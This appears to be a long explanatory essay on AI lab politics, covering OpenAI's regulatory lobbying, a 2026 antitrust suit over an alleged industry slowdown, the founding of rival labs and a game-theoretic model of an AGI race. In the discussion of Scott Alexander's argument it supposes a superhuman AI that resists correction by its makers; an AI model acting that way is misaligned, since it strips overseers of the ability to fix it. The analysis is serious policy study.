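The European episode became public in June 2023, when *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to officials in Brussels the previous September. In it, the company argued that its language model GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though people might use it for high-risk purposes. The draft law placed the heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites OpenAI's paper as an example of regulatory capture. Altman had also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the remark within days.

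SB 1047 is a better test, because it resembled what Altman had said he wanted. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have made their developers write and follow safety plans. It was milder than his own proposal in that it required no licence. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Wiener pointed out that the letter criticised no particular provision. Two former OpenAI researchers complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when it was proposed. Musk, who by then owned a lab that the bill would have covered, said California should probably pass it. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

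In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. In 2015 he had answered that argument himself, writing that some people feared regulation would let another country build superhuman AI first, but that he did not think "a little bit of regulation" would overcome the huge head start of US companies. Prior approval is more than a little regulation, however, and by 2025 China had become a much stronger competitor and OpenAI had become one of the companies with the head start.

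### How companies influence AI policy

Most research on the subject is about a different danger from the one Ng described. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, leaving out anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so lobbying that fails or produces a good law does not count.

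| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and formal lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research and supplying the computers it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models or releasing flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
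| Media capture | 7 | Influencing officials through the press |

Only three of the interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. One expert said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered because training a model could cost a billion dollars, which already kept small firms out. Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Their examples of agenda-setting were mostly arguments against regulation, such as the claim that America must avoid it to win an arms race with China. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy.

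The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047. But other writers also doubt that technology companies often seek protection from competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025 version) says the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors, though large firms have exploited existing rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) expresses more concern about AI, because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those companies for advice.

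### Did they want weak rules?

OpenAI's defenders can reply that a firm seeking protection would not lobby against the rules it had asked for, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. This is a good answer to the claim that Altman wanted heavy regulation to crush small competitors.

Critics can answer that he wanted light regulation of his own design, and the record fits this better. OpenAI preferred a threshold that its current products did not reach, a narrow reading of "high-risk", and national rules that did not yet exist over state rules that were imminent. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

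Yet this changes the charge and weakens its link with the warnings. A company that wants weak rules could more simply say that the danger is small or unproven. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls this the "Deny and Delay Playbook" and compares it with the methods of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Altman told senators the opposite. As Kennedy's question suggests, his frankness may have earned him their trust and a part in writing the rules, which would be influence through status. But he could have gained that influence without planning to, and the weak rules may reflect only what each later proposal would have cost a company that had grown very large.

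Anthropic has been more consistent but has faced the same accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had supported SB 53, the transparency law that California passed after SB 1047 failed. Amodei replied that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, which makes it poorly suited to hurting start-ups.

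A subtler version of his complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to match them. A former congressional staffer made this point in an interview with Wei and colleagues. Anthropic already published the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did too, so the law gave it little advantage over its main rivals. A company that believed its practices were necessary would also want them made law.

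### The slowdown lawsuit of 2026

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Such an agreement would need no regulator. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow its progress together for safety, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

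Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination back to July, when senior staff at several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves, but not to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption.

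Amodei had seen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. President Trump rejected calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy".

The alleged agreement would be a poor way to shut out competitors. A law could bind every lab in the country, whereas a pact among four companies would leave Meta and the Chinese labs free to catch up. The four might still save money by competing less hard, even if all their leaders were frightened of AI, and such savings are the usual reason antitrust law forbids these pacts. The plaintiffs' own lawyer, Nick Rowley, does not treat the fear as a pretext. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies were allowed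 to control its safety.

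## Did founding rival labs start the AGI race?

OpenAI's founders set out to beat DeepMind, as their private emails show. People who distrusted OpenAI then founded Anthropic and xAI, again in the name of safety, so the fear that a careless lab would reach AGI first kept leading to new competitors. It is harder to say whether this made a disaster more likely, because that depends on how DeepMind would have behaved with nobody close behind it and on whether more time would have been enough to make AGI safe.

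### Yudkowsky's charge

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that "the 'OpenAI' launch trashed humanity's chances of survival". The thread was about how much respect billionaires deserve, and his main target was Musk. He added that everything else the people involved in the launch had done in their lives was "a rounding error" by comparison.

In an interview in early 2023, Yudkowsky recalled his reaction to OpenAI's launch. Musk had come to a conference on the risk of an AI disaster, and Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people were at last taking notice. Musk then helped to found OpenAI, which Yudkowsky considered close to the worst possible response. He thought the founders were worrying about which elite would get hold of AI when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. Borrowing Musk's image of the demon, he said their answer was "to put a demon summoning circle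 in every household". He also guessed, without giving evidence, that Musk had chosen openness so that his friends would stop calling him a Luddite.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they warned Altman and Musk before OpenAI's launch. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they say they also advised Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his "relentless push" to make AI systems larger. We have only their word for these conversations.

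Yudkowsky's pessimism makes his charge harder to accept. In September 2021 he said in an online discussion that the main obstacle was technical. Even if the leading labs cooperated far better, he said, everybody would still die, because someone else would build AGI three months or two years later. If humanity had so little hope already, the launch cannot have reduced its chances much. He could reply that even a small chance of survival is worth a great deal, and that the founders made it smaller. In the same discussion he complained that researchers used up some of the remaining time whenever they published an advance.

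He had also written that there was a "nascent spirit of cooperation" before OpenAI. On the forum thread *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a reader asked what cooperation he meant and got no specific example, but there was at least one, a meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. DeepMind refused in 2017 to say whether the board had ever met. Three people familiar with the matter told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, that it had met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Larry Page both attended. Seven weeks before the meeting, Musk had agreed to Altman's plan for a competing lab.

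Still, cooperation continued after the launch. Musk and Hassabis sat on the same panel at Asilomar in 2017, and researchers from both labs published a safety method together that year.

### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky's post is an accusation more than an argument. Other people have filled in the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. A single cautious lab with a long lead could slow down near the end and spend the time making AGI safe.
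2. A second strong lab removes that option, because a leader who slows down may lose.
3. Open publication spreads the methods, which lets more developers join the race.
4. Founders who distrust the existing labs start new ones, which in turn give other people someone to distrust.
5. So the founding of OpenAI made a careless finish more likely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said in June 2025 that Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first and then use the lead to work on safety. He said Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded OpenAI because they did not trust Hassabis with that much power. The subheading of Windows Central's report, *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, attributes to Kokotajlo the claim that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator", but Kokotajlo was describing what the others feared. He joined OpenAI years after its launch and drew on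 the emails released in court, so his account is weak evidence of what Hassabis intended.

Hassabis might not have been able to carry out such a plan anyway. Google owned DeepMind, refused it more independence and later dropped the ban on military use. He would have needed Google's consent to hold back AGI just as it was about to become enormously valuable. The first step is therefore the weakest, at least as a claim about 2015.

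The second has better support. A commenter on the forum thread pointed out that two labs are harder to coordinate than one. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, but the public mostly thought Google had lost the race, and within three months Google's shares had fallen 11%. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* wrote that DeepMind had faced no real competition until Musk's decision "dramatically" heated up the race.

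Commenters in the forum thread disagreed about the third step, which concerned publication. The one who had made the point about coordination also blamed OpenAI for attracting competitors and investors by publishing its scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers give them more data and computing power. This commenter conceded that the knowledge would presumably have come out later anyway. Someone else replied that publication can reduce the pressure to race, because a lab that knows it is only weeks behind has time to stop and think about safety, and added that the nuclear arms treaties between Russia and the United States relied on each side being able to check on the other.

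Another objection was that OpenAI gave the world an early warning. If DeepMind, which had far more resources, had been the first to build GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and if larger versions turned out to be AGI, the world would have had less time between seeing the danger and facing it.

### The warnings of December 2015

People raised the worry as soon as OpenAI launched. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who later worked there, voiced it in *Wired* that December. The blogger Scott Alexander made the case at length six days after the launch, in the post that Hassabis sent to Musk two weeks later.

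In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) asked readers to imagine thinkers in 1920 who worry that one country might monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium, only parts from a Model T car, and post the instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly. Any mistake in building the bomb destroys half the world, and within a week both halves have been destroyed.

He then described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the testing. Dr. Good can still win if the best researchers understand the stakes and join her, which gives her a big enough lead to have time to work on safety. But if she publishes what she knows, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on his machine while she is still testing hers, so the most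 careless person in the world decides how fast AI develops.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same point and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have competed with DeepMind on their own, but Alexander feared that they would not have to compete alone.

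His argument depends on two stated assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in perhaps a month. He thought this plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to the first spear-carrying hominids, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. If AI develops slowly instead, he wrote, many people will have AIs of similar strength and time to adjust them, and OpenAI's approach "makes the most sense".

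The other assumption is that powerful AI is hard to control. Despite years of work and tens of millions of users, Google's map program still sometimes directed people to drive off a cliff. Google can fix such errors, but a machine more capable than its makers might resist correction. Alexander therefore thought the founders were worrying about the wrong thing when they discussed what a "Dr. Evil" would do with superintelligence. He said he would "cry tears of joy and declare victory" if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence.

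He also asked what openness was supposed to prevent. He noted that Microsoft had once seemed likely to control all of computing before Apple and Google overtook it, and that governments can break up companies that grow too strong. He would prefer constitutional government to a world secretly taken over by Google, but he did not think such a takeover would be nearly as bad as extinction.

This part of the post is weaker than the rest. Governments might be unable to break up a company with a controllable superintelligence, as he half admitted, and a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. AI progress so far also looks more like his slow case than his fast one. AI has improved over a decade through a long series of systems, with several labs at similar levels, though a sudden jump could still come. And OpenAI stopped publishing its most capable models long before they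 were as dangerous as the machine in his story.

Alexander objected mainly to openness, and he did not think OpenAI had started the race. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was already intensifying. He suspected the new lab was "an act of desperation", a risky attempt by worried people to get ahead of careless ones.

### Why the founders went ahead

Altman explained his reasoning to Musk in an email of 25 May 2015, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

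This argument leaves out the pace of development. Even if nobody can stop a technology, governments may be able to slow it down, and a new competitor may speed it up. Altman knew that governments might be able to slow it down, since he had asked them in March for rules that would "slow down the bad guys", but in the email he did not consider whether a new competitor would speed it up.

Musk has usually told the story differently. At the trial in April 2026 he testified that he got the idea of a counterweight to Google after an argument with Page, as Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google* reports. Metz and colleagues place their best-known argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015, where some of the more than 30 guests gathered to listen. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many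 kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk later described the insult as "the last straw", and the two men soon stopped speaking.

But Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan by July, so the quarrel cannot have given him the idea unless he meant an earlier argument. It may have made him more determined. It also gave him a real reason to worry, because Page ran the company that owned DeepMind and seemed not to mind if machines replaced people.

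By February 2016 Musk was writing about DeepMind as an enemy. He told Brockman and Altman that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that the best researchers would take notice. He said he had always found it better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. This is sensible in business, but in a race over a dangerous technology it leads each side to hurry more than the other's progress warrants.

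DeepMind and OpenAI were competing hard for the same few researchers before OpenAI had done any research. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind seemed to be "planning to go to war over this" and was "literally cornering people" at the field's main conference. That evening Musk told OpenAI's new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

In public the founders argued that many AIs were safer than one. When the journalist Steven Levy asked whether openness would help a Dr. Evil, Musk called it an excellent question that they had "debated quite a bit". Altman said that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones. He thought many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could stop a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to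 empower as many people as possible to have AI", as Greenspun quotes him. When Greenspun asked a friend who worked at OpenAI in 2023 whether he could now download the source code, the friend laughed.

The founders' argument holds for some dangers. A fraudster with an AI is less dangerous if every bank has one too. But the argument is weak where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with an engineered virus, and it doesn't apply to an AI that its own user cannot control.

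OpenAI's founders also seem to have stopped believing that many equally strong AIs would keep one another in check, or at least stopped acting on that belief. In July 2017, nineteen months after the launch, Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI included "the best AI results each year" and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". A lab that wanted AIs to be equally strong would not need an overwhelming advantage. The founders were also planning for a second race, this one with China. The same month, Musk sent his colleagues a news story about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed completely, and replied that OpenAI should become a company in 2018 and eventually a government project.

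### From OpenAI to Anthropic and xAI

Metz and colleagues describe a recurring paradox in which those who profess the greatest fear of AI are often the keenest to build it, because each group believes that it alone can keep the technology safe. DeepMind's founders already thought this in 2010. Suleyman saw no contradiction, since the aim was to "mitigate the downsides" and keep the benefits.

| Lab | Founded | The founders' safety reason | Whom they distrusted |
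|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | They understood the risks, so they were well placed to protect the world | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI | 2015 | No single company should control AGI | Google and DeepMind |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Someone should build AI under much tighter controls | OpenAI, after its deal with Microsoft |
| xAI | 2023 | Profit-seeking or careless people were in charge of AI | Microsoft, OpenAI and Google |

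Amodei led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. He was unhappy about Microsoft's 2019 investment because he thought it was making the lab too commercial. According to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, and left when it refused. About 15 of them founded Anthropic in 2021. But Anthropic soon needed commercial money too, and in 2023 it accepted $2 billion from Google, which OpenAI's founders had wanted to beat, and $4 billion from Amazon.

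Musk announced xAI in July 2023, after calling for a pause in AI development earlier that year. In *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, Pastis (2023) reports that Musk worried about Microsoft's control over OpenAI and had called Page "cavalier" about AI. Musk hired researchers from DeepMind and Microsoft, and took on Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser.

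Safety is a less convincing explanation for xAI than for Anthropic. Two months before the launch, Musk called himself "a huge idiot" for having left OpenAI, which sounds more like regret at missing its success than fear of AI. Founding a new lab also fits poorly with wanting every lab to pause. Still, he may have reasoned that since nobody was going to pause, he should join the race himself. Altman had made the same argument to him in 2015.

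The fourth step of the argument, that distrust produces more labs, describes what happened quite well. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Musk with xAI, all objected to the people ahead of them and responded by founding competing labs.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a race to build AGI might affect safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model with its equations.

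In the model, several teams are trying to build the first AGI. Each has a capability, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions take time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.6, there is a 60% chance that all goes well and a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

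A team that wins safely scores 1. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to take complete precautions, but its speed would then be −0.2, and the follower could overtake it with any safety level below 0.7. Winning with a safety level just under 0.7 is worth nearly 0.7 to the follower, while letting the leader win safely is worth only 0.5. The follower would therefore overtake, and the risk of disaster would be slightly over 30%.

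To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level until overtaking no longer pays. At 0.6, the follower would have to go below 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth just under 0.3, and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3. The follower gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader wins at 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. The general rule is simple:

*leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (with a maximum of 1)*

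Here the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If enmity were 1, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk would be 70%. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could take complete precautions.

The leader is therefore careful in proportion to its lead, and greater enmity between the teams makes it less careful for the same lead. OpenAI's founders had very high enmity towards DeepMind in this sense. Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be really bad news, and Sutskever and Brockman later wrote of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. A person who believes that has little reason to prefer a careful victory by DeepMind to taking risks to win.

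Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. The table shows the average risk when each team's capability is set by chance and all the teams know one another's capabilities. In the last column, capabilities vary four times as widely, so skill matters more than corner-cutting.

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 | Enmity 1, capabilities four times as varied |
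|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 42% | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% | 45% |

In the model, risk rises by far the most when a second team joins. If DeepMind had no serious competitor in 2015, the model supports Yudkowsky's decision to blame OpenAI more than later labs. If a competitor was coming anyway, OpenAI was only the third or fourth team and added much less risk.

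The teams themselves also lose by racing. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each can expect a payoff of about 0.17. That rises to 0.44 at an enmity of 0.5, and to 1 if neither team minds who wins. This is the argument for a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share any enormous profits, because a team that will share in a rival's success has less reason to fear it. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead would have a similar effect, if the rival believed it.

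Less obviously, teams may take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 don't know how capable either of them is. If a team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, but every victory becomes slightly less valuable. These effects cancel out when both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. It is 67% when they know both teams' capabilities, because a team that can see a rival just behind it knows exactly how many precautions it must drop to stay ahead.

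That seems to count against a lab that publishes its results, but teams in this model move only once and cannot make a deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose their speed repeatedly, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slow pace. The forum commenter who mentioned the arms treaties made much the same point. Although openness is dangerous between rivals who intend to race, it is useful to rivals who want to stop, because they need to check on each other.

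Models also differ on whether fear of a catastrophe can stop a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors keep racing however large the catastrophe would be, because they regard coming second as unbearable. So making lab leaders afraid of a catastrophe may do little to stop a race if they are more afraid of losing to each other.

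There is also a little evidence from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had volunteers play a simplified AI race, and those who fell behind tended to develop unsafely. Volunteers in a game risk much less than a lab does, but the result fits Musk's demand for urgency when he thought DeepMind was far ahead.

### What the model leaves out

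Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that a team can make AGI completely safe if it goes slowly enough. Yudkowsky doubts this. If nobody knows how to get above a safety level of 0.1 at any speed, a lone DeepMind would have been almost as dangerous as five competing labs. Their model therefore fits Alexander's argument, in which Dr. Good succeeds if she has enough time, better than it fits Yudkowsky's gloomier statements.

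It also assumes that every team understands the danger. The table's 0% for a single team follows from that assumption, not from evidence about monopolies. OpenAI's founders believed that Page did not understand the danger. If they were right, a more careful competitor could make the world safer.

Whether a rival lab lowers the risk depends on how careful it stays under competition, as a last example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that AGI built by Google alone would carry a 50% risk of disaster. OpenAI then enters the race with an even chance of winning. Competition raises the risk from Google's AGI to 60%, but OpenAI's would carry a risk of only 20%. The overall risk falls to 40%. If competition makes OpenAI less careful too, so that its AGI would carry a 50% risk, the overall risk rises to 55%. The founders were betting that their lab would stay careful under pressure. Its record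 since, including the safety team that never got the computing power it was promised, suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

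## Would the race have happened without them, and did safety advocates help to start it?

Technology companies were bidding against one another for AI researchers three years before OpenAI existed, so its founders did not start that competition. They probably brought the race to AGI forward by betting on language models, and their release of ChatGPT made it much more hurried. People who feared AI also contributed to the race. One of them introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, and a foundation worried about the danger gave OpenAI $30 million.

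### The bidding before OpenAI

In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, showed with AlexNet how well a neural network could recognise objects in pictures. Baidu offered the three of them $12 million to join it. Hinton refused, but the offer made him wonder what they were worth. According to Metz and colleagues, he then organised an auction for their company, which had no product. DeepMind dropped out early, after offering $10 million, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026). Microsoft quit when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and quit again. Hinton stopped the bidding between Google and Baidu at $44 million, while it was still rising, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

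Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Once he saw from the auction what large companies would pay for researchers, he decided he had to sell. Google and Facebook were both courting DeepMind by the end of 2012. Zuckerberg offered the founders more than Google did but would not accept their conditions on military use and outside oversight.

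The companies were investing in hardware too. Google disclosed in 2016 that it had been running AI chips of its own design in its data centres for more than a year. Facebook published its design for an AI server on 10 December 2015, the day before OpenAI's launch.

Computing was also getting cheaper, so more people could afford to run any given experiment. AlexNet had needed only two graphics cards made for video games. In 2023 Hassabis used this trend to argue against a pause in AI development. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that after a ten-year moratorium a "programming prodigy" in a garage would have the power of a data centre. If he is right, delay has its own drawback, because the eventual race would include many more people.

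China's national AI plan, which aimed for the country to lead the world by 2030, is weaker evidence that a race was coming anyway. The government published it in July 2017, 19 months after OpenAI was founded and two months after DeepMind's program beat Ke Jie, China's best Go player, so it can't show what Beijing would have done if neither lab had existed. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, says that Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer doubts this because countries more hostile to each other than America and China have cooperated on nuclear weapons, and because in Mallaby's own account Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons unrelated to China.

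A better objection to all this evidence is that a company can pay a fortune for AI researchers because it wants better search results or photo tags, without trying to build AGI. Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down partly because Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. The auctions of 2012 and 2013 prove that companies competed fiercely for talent, but not that anyone except DeepMind was in a hurry to reach AGI.

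### Caused, hastened or changed

Someone who says that OpenAI started the race may mean that without OpenAI there would have been no race, the race would have come later, or the labs would have run it more carefully. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI caused the race | Rivals that would never have tried to build AGI without it | Weak: companies were already bidding for the researchers, and DeepMind was already aiming at AGI |
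| OpenAI brought it forward | Rivals that had the means but were not using them | Fairly good, though nobody knows by how much |
| OpenAI changed its character | Labs that took more risks or released products faster in response | Good, especially after November 2022 |

The change in character arguably began in 2015. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best AI scientists together in one team, which he sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. That August, Musk and Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, attended the meeting of DeepMind's ethics board and heard its plans. Both then backed OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

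The single team may have been unrealistic, however. Hassabis had already tried and failed to hire Sutskever, and Facebook and Baidu were never going to give up their researchers.

### Language models and ChatGPT

OpenAI did most to hasten the race, through language models built on a method from Google. In 2017 researchers at Google Brain, the company's other AI lab, produced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* notes. Sutskever bet on making such models larger. DeepMind, OpenAI's best-equipped rival, could have done the same but chose not to. Hassabis thought little of language models, and he and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", in Mallaby's words. By about 2019 DeepMind was underestimating how much AI improves with scale, and for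 a while it fell behind.

Google would probably have built a system like ChatGPT eventually, even without OpenAI. Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, reports Hassabis's claim that leading labs had similar systems before ChatGPT's release and held them back because of flaws such as made-up facts. On that evidence, OpenAI was not far ahead by late 2022. But by then the other labs had had two years to study GPT-3, and without it their own systems might have been less advanced.

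The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 changed how the labs behaved. A few weeks earlier, Hassabis had told Perrigo, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". By February he was telling a Swiss newspaper that DeepMind was working on a competitor (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). In the spring he told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, put him in charge and began releasing models much faster.

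Mallaby concludes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". He also writes that OpenAI had hurried to launch it after hearing that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Anthropic had built one but was not about to release it. Anthropic, whose founders wanted tighter controls on AI, thus helped to speed up ChatGPT's launch.

Hassabis has some reason to remember the period before ChatGPT as more careful than it was, since his company lost the lead when that period ended. In *Demis Hassabis on our AI future* he says that if he had had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. But Fortune (2026) reports that he has also said he likes nothing better than a commercial battle. A company may also hold back a chatbot because it makes embarrassing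 mistakes rather than out of concern for safety. Still, his change of tone between November and the following spring is hard to explain without ChatGPT. By 2026, according to McDowell (2026), he was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worrying about a "race to the bottom".

Altman defends the release of ChatGPT as a public service. In The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), he says OpenAI could have kept working in private for five more years and ended up with something "jaw-dropping", but the public would have had no time to prepare for it. He has also said that he loses the most sleep over the thought that OpenAI may already have done "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT. His defence has some force, since governments took up AI risk within months of the launch. But most of those five years would also have been available for safety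 research, and he does not weigh that loss against the benefit of warning the public early.

The importance of ChatGPT's release can also be exaggerated. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, and it got 59 of 60 questions right on an advanced biology test. By October Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine and other services, so the public would soon have met it even without ChatGPT. This reduces the launch's part in starting the race, but not that of OpenAI, which had built the technology.

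### How much time was lost?

In a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that people who worried about AI in the early 2010s wanted to let DeepMind go slowly and get everything right, until Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan". He noted that the pooled forecast for superintelligence on the website Metaculus had moved from 2043 to 2031. That would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

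His readers were sceptical. One doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months. Another asked who exactly had been trying to avoid a race, since Nvidia, the big technology companies and the universities certainly hadn't. A narrower estimate came from a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. One participant thought that people with such motives had, by working at OpenAI, shortened the time to AGI by six months to three years.

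These are all guesses, and the shift on Metaculus is a poor measure of lost time, because GPT-3 and ChatGPT may have shown forecasters that AGI was already nearer than they thought, rather than brought it nearer. Google's internal plans from before and after GPT-3 would be better evidence. If Google had been planning to build a model of that size in 2021, OpenAI sped up progress by about a year. If Google had no such plan, the speedup could be much larger.

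### Yudkowsky and DeepMind's first investor

DeepMind's founders got their first large investment through Eliezer Yudkowsky. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, according to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Yudkowsky then introduced them to Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who sponsored the summit. Thiel had helped Yudkowsky get started in the field, Gizmodo reports. Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and knew that he loved chess. In 2010 he went to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where he saw a chessboard. Thiel and his firm agreed to invest about $2.25 million for nearly half of the company, according to Huxiu.

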